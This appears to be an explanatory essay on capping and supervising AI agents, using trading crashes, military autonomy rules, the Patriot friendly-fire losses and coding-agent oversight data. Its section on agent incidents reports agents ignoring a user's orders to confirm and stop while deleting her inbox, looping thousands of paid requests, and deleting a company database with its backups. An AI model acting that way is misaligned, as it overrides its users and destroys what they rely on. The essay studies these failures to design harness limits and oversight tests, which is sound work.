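Suppose the cloud-operations agent starts shutting down healthy servers by mistake, two a second, at a cost of \$50 each. An engineer notices after 60 seconds, takes 180 seconds to decide that the agent is at fault and needs 10 seconds to stop it. In those 250 seconds the agent shuts down 500 servers and the company loses \$25,000. The table shows how much each improvement would save on its own.

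| Change | Servers shut down | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | \$25,000 |
| The engineer notices in 10 seconds | 400 | \$20,000 |
| The engineer decides in 60 seconds | 260 | \$13,000 |
| The harness allows six shutdowns a minute | 25 | \$1,250 |
| The harness allows ten shutdowns, then waits for a person | 10 | \$500 |

Limiting the rate of shutdowns reduces the loss far more than having people react faster. Limiting the total number reduces it most, because once the agent reaches that limit, the loss no longer depends on how long anyone takes to respond. This matters most at night. If the engineer takes 20 minutes to wake up and notice, a limit of six shutdowns a minute still allows the loss to reach 139 servers and \$6,950, while a total limit of ten holds it to \$500.

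The loss also depends on how the harness counts shutdowns. The figure of \$1,250 assumes that it allows one every ten seconds. If it instead allows six per minute, which can all run at once, and resets its count each minute, a fault that begins just before a reset could shut down 36 servers in the same 250 seconds, at a cost of \$1,800.

The loss per action is the hardest figure to estimate. When servers back each other up, the first few shutdowns may do no harm and the last may take the whole business offline. A worst-case estimate should use the largest loss any one shutdown could cause. Limits also slow legitimate work. Shutting down 60 test servers for the night would take ten minutes at six a minute, which hardly matters, but moving customers out of a flooded data centre that slowly could be disastrous. The company can authorise a higher limit in advance for such an emergency.

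### Knight Capital: slow to stop

Stock markets have faced this problem for much longer, and their regulators have published detailed accounts of what went wrong. On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than \$460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

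A technician had copied new software to seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market but missed the eighth, which still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had traded enough shares. But Knight had moved the code that kept count in 2005, and nobody had tested the function since. When 212 customer orders activated it, the server kept sending orders, and Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

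At about 8:01 that morning, well before the market opened at 9:30 and the losses began, an internal system started sending staff emails that named the fault. It sent 97 of them, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Senior staff saw a huge position building up as soon as the market opened. The account holding it had a limit of \$2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair it while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which caused the same fault on those servers.

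Averaged over the 45 minutes, Knight made nearly 1,500 trades a second and lost about \$115 on each, or \$170,000 a second. People noticed almost at once that something was wrong, so nearly all of the loss built up while they were deciding what to do and trying to stop it. An automatic block at the account's existing limit would have acted within about a second, because Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about \$2.5 million a second. A limit that low might also have stopped healthy trading, because the account collected positions from several sources, but the unwanted positions would have reached even a \$100 million limit in about 40 seconds.

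Knight had missed an earlier chance to add such limits. In October 2011 one of its desks mistakenly traded on leftover test data and lost nearly \$7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send orders by mistake.

### Citigroup: slow to notice

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell \$58 million of European shares and instead created a sale of \$444 billion. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. The trader then checked a third field, which should have shown the true total. A data feed was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by –1 instead of by the price, and the field showed –58,000,000, which looked right.

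At 08:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of them were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader overrode the rest, which were soft blocks, with one click. A last window showed the remaining total of about \$196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

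The hard blocks had removed \$248 billion, but because they checked each company's shares separately, they rejected only the largest items and let through a sale more than 3,000 times the intended size. Citigroup's New York desk had capped the value of a whole basket since 2013, and the cap was \$4 billion by the time of the error. The FCA found that the same limit in London would have prevented the incident. The blocked items were strong evidence that something was wrong with the whole basket. If a harness blocks several steps of an agent's plan, it should hold the remaining steps until a person has looked at them.

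Further controls suspended 242 of the 284 orders that reached the trading program. The program also scheduled its sales over the rest of the day, which slowed the losses, although that was not its purpose. Even so, it had sold \$1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled everything at 09:10:30. One index of European shares fell just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and Citigroup lost \$48 million.

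The loss averaged about \$58,000 a second over almost 14 minutes. About three quarters of that time had passed when the trader noticed a strange position at 09:07. Finding the error and several attempts to cancel took up the rest. Two monitoring teams could have caught the problem sooner. One was covering for colleagues on leave and did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The other team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team did not email about the problem until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale.

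Citigroup had also loosened an automatic control in its trading program, which suspended sales of a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and did not review it until after the error. A temporary increase in an agent's limits should therefore expire automatically, as an advance authorisation does.

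### Controls and how quickly they act

Trading firms and exchanges use several layers of control because each one reduces a different part of the loss. The last column of the table gives invented equivalents for the cloud-operations agent.

| Control | When it acts | What it limits | Equivalent for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before an order goes out | Before any harm | The loss from one order | Refuse any command that affects more than five servers |
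| Limit on the rate | From the first order above the limit | Orders per second | Six shutdowns a minute |
| Limit on total exposure | When the total reaches the limit | The loss before a person has to decide | Ten shutdowns until an engineer allows more |
| Stop switch | Seconds after someone decides, or automatically | The time to stop | Withdraw the agent's access to every server |
| Price band | Whenever a trade would fall outside it | How bad a price anyone can get | Keep at least 80% of each service's servers running |
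| Trading halt | For seconds, minutes or the rest of the day | All trading during a disturbance | Pause changes by every agent during an outage |

The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, makes the first three compulsory for brokers with direct access to the market. Their controls must be designed to reject orders that exceed price or size limits, either individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. They must also stop orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. Each firm must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight paid \$12 million in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

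Knight's failure also shows that a limit has to apply at the last point before an action leaves the system. Knight had checks earlier in its systems, but the fault arose after the orders had passed them. The SEC found no adequate check just before orders reached the market, such as a comparison between the orders entering the server and those leaving it. For an agent, the equivalent point is where the harness sends a command to the outside service. Limits on the user's requests or the agent's plan will not catch a tool that repeats one approved command a thousand times.

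EU rules on algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, go further in some respects. A firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately. Its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it. The system must switch off a trading strategy after a set number of repeated executions and keep it off until a designated person switches it back on. If a firm's own checks block an order, the firm may send it only in exceptional circumstances, after its risk staff have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it.

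The rule on repeated executions suits agents particularly well, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the mistake. The rule on blocked orders addresses the weakness of Citigroup's soft warnings, which the person who had made the error could dismiss alone. A company could similarly require a colleague's agreement before an engineer raises an agent's limit.

### The flash crash and a pause of five seconds

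Some losses arise from many programs reacting to one another, and no single firm's limits can prevent them. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. US regulators traced the trigger to one large sale, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. A trader used a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

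That setting was a rate limit, but it loosened as the market became more dangerous. Very fast trading firms were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without adding lasting buyers and allowed the program to sell faster. An agent's rate limit should be a fixed number, or should tighten when something goes wrong. A limit of 5% of the servers raising alarms, for example, would loosen during an outage, so an agent causing the outage could restart more and more servers.

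People disagreed about how much the sale mattered. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, described it as genuine hedging (protection against losses on other investments) and said it made up less than 9% of trading while it was under way. That figure is mainly evidence that the program kept to its setting. A sale can still push prices down a long way if few others want to buy.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that a trading program sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 in the afternoon. At 2:45:28, an automatic control at the exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to rise, although the program went on selling until 2:51.

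The control exists to break a chain reaction. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level, and each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). This gave new buyers time to come forward before the waiting stop-loss orders pushed the price down further.

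The five-second pause is too short for a person to investigate anything, so it can work only because other programs, and people who were already watching, respond during it. A short automatic pause for an agent is likewise useful only if something happens in that time, such as a second test of whether the servers have really failed.

### Do halts help?

The recovery after the five-second pause is encouraging but weak evidence that the pause worked. The pause came exactly at the day's lowest price, according to the IFM. A control that reacts to steep falls will often act near the bottom, whether or not it causes the recovery. The market also did not return to normal at once. The gap between buying and selling prices closed quickly, but far fewer orders than before were waiting on either side, according to FIA, the futures industry's trade association. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash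 Crash* reports that members of an official advisory committee judged that the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

The pause also covered only one market. A second crisis began in shares at about 2:45, partly because many trading firms' own safety limits made them withdraw at the same time. The limits protected individual firms but left so few buyers and sellers that some shares traded for less than a penny and others for \$100,000, as WatersTechnology reports. Something similar could happen if every agent that restarts servers reached its limit during the same outage, which is another reason to escalate when an agent reaches its limit.

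In June 2010 the SEC approved trading halts for individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes them as five-minute stops after a price had moved 10% within five minutes. Such a halt starts only after the damaging trades have happened. The limit-up limit-down plan, which later replaced these halts, prevents those trades by banning any trade outside a moving band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% either way during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

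Critics of trading halts say that expecting a halt can speed up the fall it is meant to stop. If trading will end for the day once prices have fallen 7%, and they have already fallen 6%, anyone who needs to sell today has a reason to sell immediately. Economists call this the magnet effect, because those sales push prices towards the limit.

China's experience in January 2016 fits this objection. New rules stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5%, and for the rest of the day after a fall of 7%. On 4 and 7 January, prices reached the first limit, then reached the second soon after trading resumed. The authorities suspended the rules after four trading days. Investors were also worried about China's economy and currency, so prices might have fallen as far without the rules. But the two limits were close together, and the second locked sellers in until the next day, which gave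 them a strong reason to hurry. A pause of a few seconds gives sellers much less reason to rush.

A daily allowance of agent actions can also cause a rush if several teams share it, because each team has a reason to use it before the others do. Giving each team a separate allowance removes that incentive, but the company then has to check that it could bear the loss if all the teams used their full allowances on the same mistake.

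### When the user could not stop the agent

A February 2026 incident shows the same delay with an AI agent. Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, told a personal agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox anyway. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that screenshots showed her ordering it by instant message to stop. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on, according to Fortune (2026). The machine-written summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

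Much of the damage came from the time Yue needed to stop the agent, because she had already noticed the problem and knew what she wanted to do. Nobody has published exact timings, but if an agent deletes two emails a second and its user needs two minutes to reach the computer, it deletes 240 emails in that time. If the user could stop it from a phone within five seconds, it would delete ten. Yue's two safeguards, the request for confirmation and the order to stop, both depended on the model following a message. A limit in the harness, such as requiring confirmation after 20 deletions, would have worked even if the model ignored her.

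In another case, the delay was in noticing the problem. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a \$50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) summarises an incident from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. A financial company used an agent to correct discrepancies in its accounts. When the formatting tool failed on a record with a corrupted empty value, the agent kept trying to fix the record and made more than 15,000 paid requests to outside software in under an hour. This cost about \$50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

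That is more than four requests a second at about \$3.30 each. If the harness had stopped the agent after 100 requests on a single record and passed the record to an accountant, the bill would have been about \$330. Churchill argues that the company needed a limit that halts the agent, because a spending report arrives too late. The \$50,000 excludes the harm from the disrupted transactions, so a spending limit alone would not have covered the whole risk. The agent had permission to change the billing databases, and those changes needed a separate limit.

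An agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database and its backups in a single command, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, so neither a rate limit nor a quick stop would have saved the database. Nobody can react before the first action, so the worst possible loss is at least as large as the most damage one action can do. When a single action can do this much damage, the company has to reduce the possible loss per action or, if an approval gate passes the cost test, require approval beforehand.

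Railway's 48-hour delay reduces the loss from each action. Abdelwahab says the delay now also covers backups, because the agent's command had made them appear to be gone. A safeguard does little to limit the worst loss if the same command can remove it.

### AI agents in trading

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models for trading decisions could take similar positions and react in the same way under stress, which would make a shock worse. It also said that a model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. In December 2025 FINRA, which oversees US brokers, listed risks from AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, including agents that act without human approval and agents that go beyond the authority their users meant to give them. It suggested that firms consider where to involve a person and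 how to restrict what agents can do.

These warnings describe what could happen and are not based on a trading disaster caused by AI agents. Existing limits on orders and exposure apply whether a person, a simple program or an AI agent chose the trade, so they would still contain a single agent's error. They are less suited to the committee's first concern because, if a hundred firms' agents all sell at once, each can stay within its own limits while the market collapses. Only a control on the whole market can stop the selling.

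A company that runs several copies of one agent has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the copies are likely to misread the same alarm in the same way. If ten agents may each shut down six servers a minute, together they can shut down 250 servers in the 250 seconds of the first example, at a cost of \$12,500 instead of \$1,250 for one agent. The harness should count shutdowns across all agents and all their routes to the servers.

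## Letting a system act while a person can stop it

Limits in the harness cap the damage an agent can do before anyone reacts. Supervised operation within those limits avoids the wait for approval, but it works only if the person watching can notice a mistake, understand it and stop the agent in time.

### Consent and veto

Researchers who study aircraft cockpits distinguish management by consent, in which the automation acts only after the pilot agrees, from management by exception, in which it acts unless the pilot objects. An approval gate is a form of management by consent, while supervised operation and a countdown that ends with the action going ahead are forms of management by exception.

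A person can consent to an action without understanding what they agreed to. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents under instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a hidden conflict. Either the instruction had incompatible goals, or the aircraft's automation would carry it out incorrectly. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and let the automation continue. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

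If a person checks every action in time, consent and veto give the same results. They differ when nobody checks, because silence blocks the action under consent and allows it under a veto. Let $k$ be the chance that somebody checks an action in time, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The share of wrong actions that go ahead is

$$\text{consent: } k(1-d) \qquad\qquad \text{veto: } 1-kd$$

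The second is larger by $1-k$, the chance that nobody checks. The difference is the same for good actions, which makes a veto attractive when delay is harmful. The table assumes that the person catches 80% of wrong actions and stops 10% of good ones under either arrangement.

| Chance that somebody checks in time | Wrong actions that run: consent | Wrong actions that run: veto | Good actions that run: consent | Good actions that run: veto |
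|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 10% | 60% | 45% | 95% |
| 10% | 2% | 92% | 9% | 99% |

A veto is therefore an approval gate whose fallback is to act. If $B$ is the loss that a good action avoids, acting after silence is better than refusing when

$$(1-p)\,B > p\,L$$

A correct restart of the server that fails at night avoids a five-hour outage costing £12,000, so the expected gain is £11,400, while the expected loss from a wrong restart is £500. A correct database deletion saves £300 in storage over the next month, so the expected gain is £294, while the expected loss from a wrong deletion is £4,000. The restart can therefore run under a veto, but the deletion needs consent. Like any fallback that acts, the restart should also meet the conditions for advance authorisation, because on some nights nobody will be watching.

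### Noticing, understanding and stopping

A veto works only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{stop}} \le T_{\text{veto}}$$

where $T_{\text{veto}}$ runs from the moment the system shows what it is about to do until stopping it would no longer prevent the harm.

Suppose the harness announces each restart and waits two minutes for an objection. An engineer needs 215 seconds to respond: 30 seconds to notice the alert, three minutes to review the restart and five seconds to press the stop button. The restart therefore begins before the engineer has finished. A four-minute countdown would be long enough, but it costs £160 in outage every time. In the earlier figures, a three-minute review prevents an average loss of £360 and costs about £51 in the reviewer's time and refused restarts. The countdown pays for itself only if engineers respond to at least 52% of alerts. If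 they respond to one alert in five at night, the company loses less by letting the agent restart the server at once.

Noticing a problem is often the step most likely to fail. Someone who glances at a dashboard every ten minutes has a 5% chance of seeing a warning that stays up for 30 seconds. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, operators who had not noticed a problem left drones waiting for minutes, longer than the 30 seconds that one version allowed for a veto.

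A person needs longer to understand what is happening when the system has already acted, because they have to work out what has changed as well as what will happen next. They may also stop the system too late, as happened with Summer Yue. Stopping it can also leave a task such as a database migration dangerously half finished.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) lists interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles. The distinction is useful because a system can have a working stop button but nobody watching it, or an attentive supervisor who has no way to stop it.

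### The Pentagon's rule for urgent defence

For decades, armed forces have defended ships and bases against missiles with systems that act unless a person stops them. The US rules, in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), define an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator action. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

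The glossary in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), an unofficial copy of the directive, defines an operator-supervised weapon as an autonomous weapon that lets an operator step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Read literally, this definition excludes a weapon that does unacceptable damage faster than the operator can react.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and vehicles, or bases with people in them, against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack uses so many weapons at once that the defenders cannot deal with each one. The exempt weapons may select only equipment as targets. A separate exemption covers operator-supervised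 defence of remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles, whether or not the attack is urgent.

The exemption removes only the senior review. The weapon still has to pass realistic testing and a legal review, and its operators still need training. If it cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commanders intended, it must end the engagement or ask the operator. These conditions resemble those of a good advance authorisation, but the directive does not define "time-critical" or specify how many seconds an operator needs.

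An earlier Department of Defense version of the exemption covered the defence of manned installations and platforms, and explicitly ruled out selecting humans as targets. The 2023 version limits targets to materiel and adds networked defence, in which the weapon can be located away from the base it protects. The directive relies mainly on review and testing and, as a commentary in War on the Rocks points out, bans no type of autonomous weapon outright.

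Two features limit its use as a model for AI agents. It excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it would not cover even a military version of the account lock. It also lets a weapon's classification depend on how people intend to use it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, some weapons that can operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict them. A company creates the same weakness when it gives an agent permission to delete databases and relies on a written instruction to ask first, rather than on a gate in the harness.

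The directive is under revision. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required yearly reviews afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). One aim of the memorandum, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that adversaries might trick hastily fielded systems into causing them.

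The deadline was in early September, but no revised text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest available. Congress was considering its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate proposal that may not become law and a House bill that would leave more to the Pentagon.

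Voice of America reported in November 2026 that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to the report, no written statement included this, and in China's account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither version specifies whether a human veto is enough.

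### The Patriot deaths of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. One was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official British inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. Their system sent an automatic request for identification and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, in line with their rules of engagement, killing both men in the aircraft.

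Several failures had led the system to show the wrong symbol and weakened the crew's check on it. The system's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit the Tornado's descent. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice at spotting false alarms.

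A person decided to fire, so this was a failure of consent. The crew's approval added little protection because nearly everything they knew about the target came from the system they were supposed to check. The deadline also depended on the system's mistake. A real missile would have left them about a minute, but a friendly aircraft on its way home gave them no reason to hurry. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. The same problem arises with an AI agent if its own diagnosis determines how long the reviewer has to decide.

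The second loss came closer to a failure of veto. John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s, describes it in an account published by the US think tank CNAS (2017). The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode and an automatic mode, in which it can fire without a further command. By Hawley's account, a false missile track appeared on 2 April 2003 and a commander ordered the launchers made ready, but did not order them to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it launched once the launchers were ready and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. The commander might have intervened with a better understanding of what the order would set off. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment made this kind of mistake most often.

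The two losses made up 18% of the Patriot's engagements in the invasion, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports nine apparent successes against Iraqi missiles, which would bring the total to eleven engagements. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

The British inquiry called for more research on how the Tornado's identification equipment could fail and for closer planning of airspace. A senior commander added that every aircraft should test its identification equipment with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit should show a warning for every type of failure. These changes would give a Patriot crew better evidence without requiring them to think faster.

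The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. It also found that identification systems had performed poorly. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the report as calling this weakness "not exactly a surprise", and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

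Giving operators more control would probably have prevented the second loss, in which nobody had ordered the system to fire. In the Tornado case, the operators already had the final decision. They needed a second source of information, more practice with false alarms, or permission to wait.

### Experiments with military decision aids

Laboratory studies help explain why a final human decision can add so little. In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, Cummings (2004) considers software that helps an operator quickly choose which Tomahawk cruise missile to redirect in flight when an urgent new target appears. Cummings argues that a single recommended answer discourages people from looking for evidence against it, and that time pressure can make this worse.

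In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman tested automated aids on 18 participants who had to match weapons to targets. Some aids organised the information, while others recommended a decision. Correct advice made people faster. But when the automation was usually right, its occasional mistakes reduced accuracy more if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. The experiment was small, but it supports giving supervisors the underlying facts as well as the recommendation. MIT Technology Review describes how the Patriot showed its operators the computers' conclusions as icons.

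Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied a much larger group of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, many of them saw advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI system, and they could then change their answer. Some descriptions made the adviser sound more competent than others did.

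People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. A short introduction to an AI tool could therefore make new supervisors overconfident in it. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and the study compared people who already differed in their knowledge instead of training them. It also did not test different deadlines, as the earlier civilian experiments did.

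The US Air Force has recently run trials comparing AI planning aids with people on speed and quality. In a 2025 experiment called DASH-2, officers and software devised plans for responding to simulated battlefield problems. The Air Force reported that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were workable. The software was up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best tool's options were workable. In an earlier, less favourable description, a Space Force general said that the machine produced ten plans in about eight seconds while people produced three in 16 minutes, but that not all of the machine's plans were workable.

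The 97% comes from the best tool, so it probably overstates how well an average one would do. These figures also measure the quality of the plans, not how well officers catch a bad one. If each plan takes two minutes to check, ten plans take 20 minutes, so an aid that writes them in eight seconds saves little time unless officers check fewer of them. As planning gets faster, human review takes up a larger share of the total time, and the temptation to shorten it grows.

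### Reported checks of 20 seconds

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported on this temptation in war, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. According to the report, the officers knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

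The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions and the military's own rules. The accounts conflict on what the system did and how carefully people checked its output, and no public records settle the matter.

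If the report is accurate, the checks were short more because there were so many targets than because each one was urgent. One person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 9,250 hours at 15 minutes each. A larger team or a shorter list could have allowed the longer checks, but neither would give an operator more time when a missile is a minute away. Even with more time, the check would have missed most mistakes, because confirming a target's sex could not reveal that the system had confused one man with another.

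### A system that takes over at the last moment

Automatic ground-collision avoidance reverses the usual roles of person and system. The pilot flies the aircraft, and the software takes control only when a crash is almost certain. The US Air Force began installing one such system, Auto GCAS, in F-16 fighters in 2014, after developing it for decades with NASA and Lockheed Martin.

The system continually predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a stored map of the terrain and calculates the latest moment at which it could still pull up. If the pilot has not reacted by then, it rolls the wings level, climbs hard and returns control. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and staying out of the pilot's way, because pilots would switch off a system that interfered with normal flying. Engineers therefore delayed the takeover until roughly the last second and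 a half, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and the aircraft dived towards the ground. The instructor shouted over the radio, but the student could neither consent nor veto. The system pulled the aircraft up, and the pilot recovered. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots.

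This division of labour works because physics determines the last safe moment, and one manoeuvre is right in nearly every case. However, the system relies on its terrain map and does not prevent collisions with other aircraft. Most of a cloud-operations agent's decisions are less predictable, but some have a similar boundary. If an engineer types a command that would leave a service with no running servers, the harness can refuse it at the last moment. Nobody has to notice the mistake within a second, and the engineer keeps control of everything else.

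### How people supervise coding agents

As they gain experience, many users of coding agents switch from approving each action beforehand to letting the agent act and stopping it when necessary. Anthropic measured this shift in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Claude Code's default settings at the time required users to approve each action, according to the copy of the study in The Greek Courier. New users still let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

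Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Blockchain News. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping. Both changes fit a move to supervised operation. Users who approve every action seldom need to interrupt because they can refuse at the prompt, but once they switch the prompts off, they can object only by interrupting. The higher rate may therefore mean that users object in a different way, without being any more watchful.

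The Decoder concluded more cautiously that experienced users do not intervene much more often. This is fair in absolute terms, because they left about 91% of turns uninterrupted. The relative increase is large, but it starts from a low level.

Anthropic found that in 32% of interruptions people supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Such interruptions keep the work on course, but few of them seem to have been attempts to prevent serious harm.

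The length of an agent's turn affects how useful a veto is. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A user who needs a minute to understand a change will often still be reading when a typical turn ends. A 45-minute turn leaves plenty of time to step in, but the user has probably moved on to other work.

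Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, went from an average of 5.4 interventions a session to 3.3 over several months, while Claude's success on their hardest tasks rose. The two findings are compatible because this one follows a group of staff as the product improved, while the other compares users with different amounts of experience. The drop shows that fewer interventions can accompany better work, although fading attention could also explain it.

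The study cannot show whether the move to a veto made anyone safer. It counts interruptions but not the dangerous actions that users failed to interrupt, so it gives no detection rate. If one turn in 100 contained a dangerous action, users who interrupted 9% of turns could have stopped all of these actions or none of them. The study also does not establish whether interruptions came before or after the harm. Individual users may not have changed their habits, since those who had bad experiences may have left before reaching 750 sessions, and those who stayed may have given the agent different work.

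Anthropic also estimated that, among agents other companies had built on its models, 73% of actions had a person involved in some way and only 0.8% were irreversible. It made these estimates by running a model on the agents' records, which did not always show what happened elsewhere. Even if the estimates are right, a million actions would include 8,000 irreversible ones. A person who is "involved" could prevent harm if they had to approve each of these beforehand, but not if they only read about them the next day.

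## Testing whether the oversight works

To find out whether reviewers stop bad proposals, a company has to send them some. The harness places these known bad proposals, called seeded errors, among the real ones and never carries them out, even if the reviewer approves them. The company cannot use a detection rate from published research instead, because most studies of human oversight either use artificial checking tasks or are conceptual, as Dhanorkar and colleagues point out.

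Airports already test baggage screeners this way. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, by Hofer and Schwaninger, describes X-ray machines that insert images of fake threats during routine screening and then show screeners whether they caught each one. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a similar rule for US clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, who wrote that paper, work at Apollo Research, which has seeded failures into agents' records to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's automatic monitors. They know of no comparable public test of the staff who review what such monitors flag.

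### Seeding the errors

Engineers first write the bad proposals for the test. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, suggests using invented failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) adds proposals with ambiguous scope. For the cloud-operations agent, one proposal might be to delete a database that looks abandoned but that the payroll program read yesterday.

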